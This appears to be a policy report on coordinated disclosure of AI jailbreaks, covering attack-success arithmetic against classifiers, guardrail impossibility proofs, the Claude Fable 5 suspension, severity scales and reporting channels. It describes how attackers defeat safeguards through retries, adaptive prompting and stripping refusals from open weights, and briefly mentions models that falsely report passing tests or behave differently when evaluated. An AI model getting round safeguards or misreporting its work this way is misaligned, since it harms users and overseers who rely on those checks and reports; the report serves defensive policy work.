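Suppose a safeguard lets a technique through with probability *s* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

which is the leak formula for embargoes with attempts in place of parties. If the safeguard blocks the technique 99% of the time, *s* is 1%. The attacker has about a 5% chance of success in five attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 299. A safeguard that blocks 99.9% brings the figure for 100 attempts down to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is back at 63%.

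A 99% block rate is realistic, since the classifier Anthropic built in June 2026 against one reported jailbreak of Fable 5 blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. But a classifier with that rate might let each request through one time in a hundred, or it might always block 99 requests and always pass the hundredth. If it always blocks the request an attacker cares about, repeating that request word for word won't work.

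Monitoring and bans also break the independence assumption, because a failed attempt can prevent the next one. Suppose the developer bans the account after each blocked attempt with probability *d*. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned when one blocked attempt in ten leads to a ban, and a 2% chance when half of them do. Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed. Attackers can open new accounts, so the developer also has to make accounts hard to get.

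Attackers can improve their odds by learning from each refusal, as in Franco's tests of adaptive attacks on Fable 5. The 63% is therefore an illustration, and the real figure could be much higher or lower.

One successful jailbreak may also be of limited use to someone who needs many good answers for a long technical project. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, which it answered correctly 74% of the time. Under two attacks that disguised the requests and answers, its accuracy fell to 49% and 32%. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores lower if it needs skilled prompting and many retries.

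### Is a perfect guardrail possible?

In June 2026 NIST publicised a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, who summarised it as showing that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

The argument in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. Vassilev imagines a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if someone supplies a valid proof. He argues that every checker will fail to verify some true statement:

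1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Take a blocked prompt *x* and a number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some *x*. Someone could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and proofs until it finds a verified case, and outputs that *x*.
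4. The search program is short, because only the number *n* inside it grows, and writing *n* down takes about log₂ *n* bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* and still outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore never verify it.

This shows a limit on what a checker can prove about the length of programs, but not that a harmful prompt gets through. The policy already blocks the prompt *x*, and a filter can block it without knowing how long a program must be to print it. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some prompts "will evade any policy", but the proof does not show this. His version for prompts of limited length has the same gap.

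The conclusion is true only if the guard must also allow harmless prompts. Nothing can get past a guard that refuses every prompt, but such a guard would be useless. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers an idealised model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a perfect guard, which blocks everything harmful and allows everything harmless, exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine correctly whether a text breaks it.

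If a model can be prompted to produce any text, a perfect guard for it would provide an algorithm for deciding whether a given text is forbidden. One could search for a prompt that makes the model produce the text, then check whether the guard blocks it. An algorithm can decide whether a text breaks a ban on a list of phrases, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is undecidable, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. For an undecidable policy, any guard that stops all the forbidden texts also stops infinitely many harmless ones.

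Real models produce answers of limited length, so the number of possible answers is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle. The theorem does not show how to build one or what resources it would need, and it sets no minimum on the average error rate. Neither proof establishes how likely an attack is to succeed or how much effort it takes to find one, and Vassilev's does not show attackers how to find a prompt that works. He argues that adding rules against newly discovered prompts makes the attackers' task harder.

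Amer and colleagues also note that a monitor can reliably prevent any action on a fixed list if it sees every action a program takes and can stop each one. Developers can therefore repair some agents more completely than they can repair a model, as with the faulty permission check in Claude Code.

NIST advises developers to keep searching for new jailbreaks, update the guardrails continually, and limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than attackers have. The test results support this advice better than the theorem does, because they show that developers can make attacks much harder but that experts still succeed.

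### Open-weight models

Classifiers, bans and access limits work because the attacker has to go through the developer's servers. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the classifier and has no account to ban. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals, or retry a prompt as often as they like without anyone noticing. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

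A developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, so a warning does little to stop those who took a copy to misuse it, and they may not need a jailbreak.

The warning can help businesses that run the model for other people. Suppose a bank builds its customer chatbot on an open-weight model. The attackers are outsiders who send messages to the bank's server, and the bank can install the corrected version, add a classifier or limit what the chatbot can do. A warning about prompt injection would help even more, because the bank and its customers would be the victims. But the developer usually has no list of such businesses, so it can reach most of them only by telling everyone.

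Choosing a publication date is hard when hosted and open-weight models share a flaw. The hosted services might be fixed in days, but some downloaded copies will never get a fix. Publishing the technique exposes businesses that are slow to update, but those businesses won't know they need to update if the finders stay silent. A notice could describe the remedy and the kind of attack without including a working prompt, although skilled attackers might work out the rest.

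*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that disclosure programmes now have to consider copies of a model that other people have trained further and that nobody controls. It cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap lasts, fixing a hosted model keeps a given ability from attackers for some months, until a downloadable model catches up.

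### What would an embargo buy?

An embargo is useful if it stops attackers from learning a technique before a fix is ready. Classifier updates seem fast enough for this. Sangfor's take a day or so and Anthropic's took about two weeks, well within the 30 days that several organisations are adopting for software.

Fixes to hosted models are also harder for attackers to study. Attackers can examine a software patch to find the flaw, as happened with Dirty Frag, but they can't download a change to a classifier on a company's own server. They may notice that a prompt has stopped working, but only if they already had the prompt. Rival AI companies could therefore finish their fixes on different days with less danger to one another than browser makers face.

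Keeping a jailbreak secret can be useless if attackers can cheaply find the same one or others like it. FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, so an embargo on one of them would have left attackers with 62 others. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so keeping a jailbreak of either model secret would be much more useful. Embargoes help developers with strong safeguards most. A company with weak safeguards gains less from the same confidential warning because attackers have easier ways in, and warning it adds one more party that could leak the flaw.

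If a technique is already circulating, an embargo can't keep it secret, and the best course is to warn everyone quickly. Vassilev observes that when attackers exploit a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon uses it against other systems that share it.

Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak the full score for discoverability if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but a leak could suddenly raise the severity, and a company that gave the flaw low priority during the embargo might be unprepared. Anthropic may also raise the rating of a jailbreak that has no near-term fix. Such a flaw would need the longest embargo, and the longest embargoes are the most likely to fail.

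Deciding when an embargo should end is also harder. Software vendors can publish once the patch is ready, but if a classifier blocks a jailbreak 99% of the time, publishing the exact prompt invites many more people to try it, and some will succeed. The companies would have to agree on a success rate low enough to justify publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period, while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers private.

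The companies receiving the warning are also competitors, as Intel, AMD and Arm were. The remark that hinted at Meltdown came from an engineer at AMD, whose processors did not have that flaw. A company that shares a flaw has a reason to stay silent because its customers are at risk, but one whose model resists the jailbreak has less to lose from a leak and might even like customers to know. A coordinator often can't tell which companies have the flaw until they test for it, so some recipients will probably turn out not to have it.

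Existing confidentiality agreements can keep a flaw secret indefinitely from other companies whose models share it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings. Neither clearly allows a researcher to tell the other affected companies. An embargo would include those companies and would have an end date.

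### Flaws that nobody attacks

Some model flaws do harm without an attacker. Suppose testers discover that a coding model sometimes reports that its program passed a test the model never ran, or that it behaves more carefully when it recognises that someone is evaluating it. Users who trust its reports are at risk.

Secrecy does little to protect users when the flaw is that a model sometimes lies about its work, because an outsider who learns of it can't do much with the information. Users who know about the flaw can act before it is fixed, by checking the results themselves or by not letting the model release software alone. Other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own models. Testers should confirm the finding before it is disclosed, which justifies a short delay but not an embargo until the flaw is fixed.

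The wait for a repair could be very long. If a developer trains a model on the cases its testers caught, the model might become honest, or it might only stop lying in situations that resemble the test. The developer would have trouble telling which. Amer and colleagues caution that a detector's past successes do not show that it will catch unanticipated forms of deception.

Some flaws are exceptions because knowing about them lets somebody do harm that they could not easily have done before. If a hidden phrase makes a model behave deceptively, anyone who learns the phrase can use it, so whoever finds it has good reason to keep it secret while users replace the model. The same applies if a model can be induced to repeat private emails from its training data.

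The test questions may deserve more protection than the finding. If testers publish them, later models may learn from them and pass without having become more honest. Developers could announce the behaviour publicly and share the questions privately with rivals, so that they can run the same test. Neither step would have to wait for a fix.

A developer may still prefer to keep a flaw secret because the news is embarrassing and could be expensive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from documenting their models' risks, since the records might help prove negligence. A company can argue that publicizing a jailbreak would help attackers, but it would struggle to make that argument about a model that misleads its own users.

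## What happened when a jailbreak of one company's model was reported to the US government?

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of its safeguards. The government used export controls, a power unrelated to handling software flaws, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone.

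### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards had to keep the public from using that ability, and Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch.

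According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic's account mentions only Amazon. It says the Amazon researchers got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

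On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using either model. US export controls can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living in the US, including some of Anthropic's staff, as Tom's Hardware reported. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes this as the first time the government had used these powers to restrict an AI model.

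On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

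### What the tests found

While the models were offline, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and checked whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. Many could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration. It named eight: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, on sale since October 2025.

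These results are strong evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests on its own behalf and did not describe how it set them up. A weaker model can find a flaw much more easily if the tester already knows which piece of code contains it and asks about that piece. Outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat the comparison.

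Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic expects the answers in the remaining cases to lack the detail an attacker would need. But the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so a user who repeats the Amazon researchers' requests may get much the same help from it unless its safeguards block them. The new classifier therefore probably did little to stop anyone from finding the vulnerabilities in the report. It may still be worth having, because the same technique might have drawn out something that only Fable 5 could do.

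CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement was about the safeguards as a whole, not how serious Amazon's finding was. Resilient Cyber says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim that.

### How serious was the bypass?

During the suspension, Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS quotes both descriptions, which are compatible because a trustworthy company can report a narrow jailbreak.

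By 30 June Anthropic had settled on a lower rating. It sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor one gets the model to do something the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far in the minor group and called the behaviour in Amazon's report routine defensive work. Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bug bounty programme, has talked on a podcast about reviewing parts of the report, and Resilient Cyber appears to count her among the outsiders who share Anthropic's view.

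After restoring the model, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not stop. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers block in many cases but not all. Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which they should block. By that list, Fable 5 gave the Amazon researchers at least one answer it should not have, the exploit code, even though a much weaker model would have written the same code.

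Anthropic showed that weaker models could match the answers in the report. The government still had reason to worry about what else the same technique might get from a model with Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any of those abilities, but it has not published a test of this. One test would be to collect vulnerabilities that the weaker models miss, then count how many Fable 5 finds with and without the technique.

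One argument against the government's order is that the existence of a jailbreak was already known. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that no model is likely to resist every jailbreak. According to CNAS, the documentation published with Fable 5 reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. If any jailbreak had been enough to justify the order, the government could have issued it on the day of the release.

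### Who heard about it, and when?

In an ordinary disclosure, Amazon and Anthropic could have asked a coordinator such as CERT/CC how serious the flaw was. But no neutral coordinator appears in either CNAS's or Anthropic's account. The government ended up judging a dispute it had learned about only days earlier.

Neither account gives the date Amazon told Anthropic or establishes whether officials heard first. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model", so the company apparently knew before the order. But it can't have had long to respond, since the order came only three days after the release.

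Amazon is both a downstream vendor for Anthropic, since it sells access to Claude through its cloud service, and a rival that builds its own models. Both companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. On 4 June, five days before the release, the forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that the forum had set up a way for developers to share information about threats. The forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement that covers vulnerabilities as well as threats. Neither CNAS nor Anthropic mentions anyone using the agreement for the Fable 5 report.

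They do not mention a warning to OpenAI or Moonshot either. Whether those companies needed one depends on how their models came to match Fable 5's answers. If GPT-5.5 found the vulnerabilities when simply asked, there was no safeguard to bypass, and OpenAI had nothing to repair. If it found them only with the same technique, it shared the flaw, and OpenAI should have heard about the technique before 30 June. Anthropic's public account describes the behaviour the technique produced but not how to reproduce it, so a rival could not have used the account to test its own model.

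The Commerce Department's order also differed from a listing in CISA's catalog, which requires evidence of attacks. Anthropic and CNAS mention no attacks that used the Amazon technique. The order restricted who could use the model and left its maker to work out how to comply. Glasswing's partners also lost access to Mythos 5, although they were using it to find and repair flaws.

Anthropic has since promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. It will also take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse that President Trump created by executive order on 2 June. Under these promises, the government receives jailbreak reports early and by agreement, which is closer to coordinated disclosure than what happened in June. The promises are voluntary, unlike the reporting duties in China and the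 EU.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Developers couldn't tell which reports to handle first, and governments had no standard for when to step in. It outlined a scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes, which Anthropic defines as follows:

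- **Capability gain:** How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? The top score is 4, for output that matches the work of experts or speeds experts up a great deal. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could tell which parts to use.
- **Breadth:** How many different targets or types of attack does the technique work for? If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
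- **Ease of weaponization:** Once someone has the technique, how much effort and skill do they need to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

The capability axis concerns knowledge of hacking, and the weaponization axis concerns skill with AI models. A jailbreak that helps expert hackers a lot but works only for someone who has spent months learning to prompt the model would score high on capability and low on weaponization.

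The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or Informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, but does not give a number. A critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one if "several" means three, and 125 times if it means five. The levels are therefore better for ranking jailbreaks than for measuring the harm they could do.

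If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise the calculated level is a minimum, which assessors may raise if they think the formula understates the danger. They might do so if the model produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique rarely works. They might also do so if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if attackers could combine it with other unfixed jailbreaks.

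Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's score depends on the date. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find the flaw in Log4j before any other tool could, the jailbreak would get a higher level because an attacker would have gained a real capability. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today would score CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero.

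The Log4j flaw still has a CVSS score of 10.0, because CVSS rates the damage the flaw could do, and that hasn't changed for unpatched copies. CJS rates what the jailbreak adds.

A CJS level therefore goes out of date even if nobody fixes the flaw. If the eight-month gap that CAISI found between open-weight and closed models lasts, a jailbreak that unlocks the latest abilities could fall to CJS-0 in less than a year, as soon as people can download a model with the same abilities. A report of a CJS level needs to include the assessment date and the models used for comparison.

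### A problem for shared flaws

Measuring capability gain makes sense for one company's model, but it could hide a flaw that many companies share. Suppose five rival models are equally good at hacking and one jailbreak works on all of them. Each company measures capability gain by comparing its model with the tools attackers already have. If those tools include the other four jailbroken models, the gain is zero, and all five companies could rate the same dangerous jailbreak CJS-0.

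Anthropic's draft counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, but does not seem to specify whether to assess them with safeguards on or off. Counting jailbroken models is realistic, because an attacker will use whichever model is easiest to break. But when several developers share a flaw, this makes it look less serious, because each company's model is compared with others that have the same flaw. A coordinator could avoid this by scoring the jailbreak once for the whole group, against what attackers could do if all five companies had fixed it.

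### Would a score have prevented the suspension?

In Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding gave no capability gain, because every weaker model could write the same exploit demonstration and many could find the vulnerabilities. It would probably have been rated CJS-0. Its breadth was above zero, since the technique found several vulnerabilities, but that would not have changed the rating.

The government might not have accepted that result in the middle of June. It had a report from a company it trusted and no comparison with other models, and Anthropic had not yet done the tests. Officials could have used the scale to work out which question to ask, but somebody would still have needed to run eight or more models on the same code to answer it. That might have taken a day or two if the testers had the report, far less time than the suspension. A scale both sides had accepted in advance might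 therefore have shortened the dispute, or led the government to ask for the comparison before it acted.

Both sides could also have agreed on the score but disagreed about what to do. CJS has no rule for when a government should restrict a model. Anthropic's commitments concern jailbreaks at the top of the scale, for which it will begin to deploy preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that the government match its response to the risk. As the risk increased, the government could ask for a fix, limit access to people whose identity the company has checked, or cut off public access.

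CNAS proposed four axes of its own. Most of them are close to Anthropic's:

| What an assessor asks | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much skill does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| How many people can get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
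| Does it work in long tasks as well as single exchanges? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth could matter for an AI agent because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may fail when the model has to carry out a long attack, which gives the safeguards many chances to detect it. CNAS's universality axis also extends beyond hacking, so its scale could rate a technique that works on requests about both cyberattacks and biological weapons.

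0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of AI flaws, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The score measures how much prohibited content the model produces on subjects such as drugs and chemical weapons, according to Thal (2026). An accurate recipe that anyone could find in a library might score high on 0DIN's scale and low on capability gain.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The system probably grew out of Anthropic's draft, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum and were already working on that draft.

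The clearest change is that the proposal now comes from the Forum, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor. The other five members in June were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI, which makes Grok, were not members. Grok did worst in FAR.AI's tests, so a scale that only the Forum's members use would miss some of the models attackers are most likely to turn to.

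Ferreira names capability gains, scope and ease of deployment as criteria, which match three of Anthropic's four axes. The fourth, discoverability, is missing, though a short list like this is weak evidence that the Forum dropped it. Leaving it out would keep a jailbreak's rating the same whether or not it leaked, and companies could not put off fixing a dangerous one because it was still secret, but they would have to track leaks separately.

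### What CVSS's record suggests

CVSS has given vendors, security teams and regulators a common way to describe severity for nearly two decades, but it has been a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was equivalent to picking them at random.

CJS improves on CVSS by taking account of what attackers can already do. But like a CVSS base score, it leaves out which system the flaw is in. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with an AI agent that can change a company's live systems. The same jailbreak is a far bigger risk in the agent, because the agent can act on the attacker's requests. A bank that builds on a hosted model would need to adjust the developer's rating for its own use, and most organisations never made that kind of adjustment to their CVSS scores.

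Security teams also came to rely on evidence of attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses more than 1,400 pieces of data about a flaw to estimate the chance that attackers will use it in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS can cover the same risk as CVSS with about an eighth of the repair work. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be hard to build, because attempts on a hosted model are visible mainly to the company that runs it, whereas thousands of organisations could see attackers scanning the internet for Log4j.

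The June episode suggests another risk, which is that a number gives an impression of agreement and officials under pressure may treat a high one as an instruction to act. CJS-3 would have sounded alarming on 12 June even if it was based on a hurried guess about what weaker models could do. CERT/CC's analysts had a similar worry about CVE numbers for machine-learning flaws.

### Companies grading their own models

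A developer has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own model a low severity rating, because a high one could frighten customers or, after June, bring another government order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, whose organisation tests models for many leading developers, report that the companies listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Resilient Cyber expects a scale owned by those companies to face the same doubts as one that software vendors ran for their own flaws.

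The floor rule helps only a little, because it stops a company from lowering the total once someone has scored the four axes but doesn't stop the company from choosing low scores. The most important choice is whether the capability gain is zero, and in June that depended on tests that Anthropic designed and ran.

Software vendors already assign many of the CVSS scores for flaws in their own products. But outsiders can check a score against a published formula and, once the flaw is public, against the flaw itself. Companies may never publish a dangerous jailbreak in enough detail for outsiders to check its rating, and outsiders would also need access to the model and permission to try the jailbreak. Someone independent therefore has to see the evidence before the public can trust the rating.

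One candidate is OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers. Both editions of its list of risks for applications built on language models, from 2023 and 2025, rank prompt injection first, and OWASP counts jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, gives numerical scores to flaws in AI systems, starting with AI agents. It covers manipulated models, poisoned training data and agents that pursue the wrong goals, and it has adopted SSVC's decision trees. Its founding members include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as NIST, CISA, MITRE and the bank JP Morgan.

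Resilient Cyber calls OWASP the most natural home for a jailbreak scale. Its author is one of the project's founding members, but the argument doesn't depend on that connection. Companies that run AI models would take part alongside the customers and agencies that bear the risk, and with a single scale, nobody would have to translate between rival ones. OWASP would add independent control of the rules, but someone would still have to apply them to a secret jailbreak within days.

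CNAS would give that job to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them and similar techniques on models from across the industry, rate their severity and decide what to publish. This process would have answered the central question in June, because the same testers would have tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and its rivals. It would also show which other developers had the flaw.

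But the government is not neutral either. It was one side of the dispute over Fable 5, and the NSA, which spies on foreign networks, could itself use a technique that makes a model write exploits. Moonshot is unlikely to send reports to the government. CAISI could reduce this problem by publishing its scores and the list of models it compared, while keeping the prompts private. A developer that disagreed could then run the same comparison and dispute a particular result.

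## Who passes model flaws between developers now, and what would work better?

No organisation has the job of taking a jailbreak report from one AI developer to every other developer whose model has the same weakness. Several do part of it:

| Route | Who can send | Who receives | What they share | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its six member companies | The other members | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | General progress reports |
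| CERT/CC | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | The companies CERT/CC contacts | Flaws in any company's product | A vulnerability note |
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone | MITRE, which coordinates with other organisations | Incidents involving any AI system | Nothing from the report |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Researchers | 0DIN, which coordinates with other organisations | Flaws in any AI system | The finding, in some cases |
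| Weapons bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI | Researchers the company accepts | That company | Jailbreaks that give help with weapons of mass destruction | Nothing without the company's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Anthropic, and any other company the finder tells | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with hacking | The finding, once Anthropic and the finder agree on timing |

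### A private exchange among six companies

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before that, the Forum had tried sharing information less formally. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

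The agreement covers flaws in the most advanced models, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data. It also covers threats, such as the methods people use to try to break into a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. These limits seem to rule out using a rival's jailbreak in a sales pitch.

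In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that sharing vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols had helped its members make their models safer. It did not say how many jailbreaks members had shared or how quickly, and it gave no example of a company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. A collection of known jailbreaks is useful for training a safeguard classifier, but a company could add to the collection every few months without warning its rivals on the day it finds a new jailbreak.

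Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, but the researchers consulted experts between June and August 2025, only a few months after the Forum's agreement.

The exchange leaves out SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, as well as Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies, but in May it still described this as future work. Chinese companies would be difficult to include. If China's disclosure rules cover model flaws, a company that learned of a flaw in its own product through the exchange might have to tell the Chinese government within 48 hours. The American members would probably share less if they expected that.

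### Routes open to outsiders

A researcher who does not work for a Forum member has to report a flaw some other way. CERT/CC's process is the closest to ordinary software disclosure, since its staff contact the affected companies and publish a note. Its April 2025 warning about two jailbreaks also reached companies outside the Forum, including DeepSeek and Mistral. But Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the developers' own reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE.

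MITRE ATLAS catalogues the methods attackers use against AI systems, and MITRE collects incident reports for it. The report form has 53 fields, the most of any form in the survey, and 15 are required. Mozilla's 0DIN form has only ten fields, nine of them required. 0DIN pays for reports, so researchers can earn money for finding a flaw in a model even if its developer offers no reward.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and let the company grade the report against criteria they cannot see.

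Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and may also report it to other affected companies. Anthropic set it up after the government restricted Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risk does.

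Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives, a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting illegal content, and found that neither had a place to describe the method used to get a harmful answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

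One unanswered email is weak evidence about a company, and SpaceXAI may have acted without telling him. But nine months later, Grok was the easiest to jailbreak of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, so any fixes were not enough.

None of these routes is designed to reach a small company that builds its chatbot on another developer's model. The company may learn about a jailbreak from its supplier or a public note, or it may never learn about it.

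### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems. Eight coordinate with other organisations in some way, including channels run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nine allow public disclosure, and only three let reporters stay anonymous. There was little sign of developers warning their competitors, so the figure of eight probably reflects the channels' policies more than what happens to a typical report.

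The tool they built, also called FLARE-AI, saves the finder from filling in a separate form for each recipient. It works in four steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. The form then asks only the questions that fit those answers. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.
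3. The tool turns the answers into a report in a standard format that computers can process. The reporter can download it and stop there, because the tool does not store reports.
4. A reporter who wants to send it chooses from dozens of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators. If the report names a model, the tool adds that model's developer and other relevant bodies to the list.

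Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the tool was released in July 2026 and routes reports into CERT/CC's process. Several of the organisations that helped design it have committed to connecting their systems. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had found, and removed points of confusion. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

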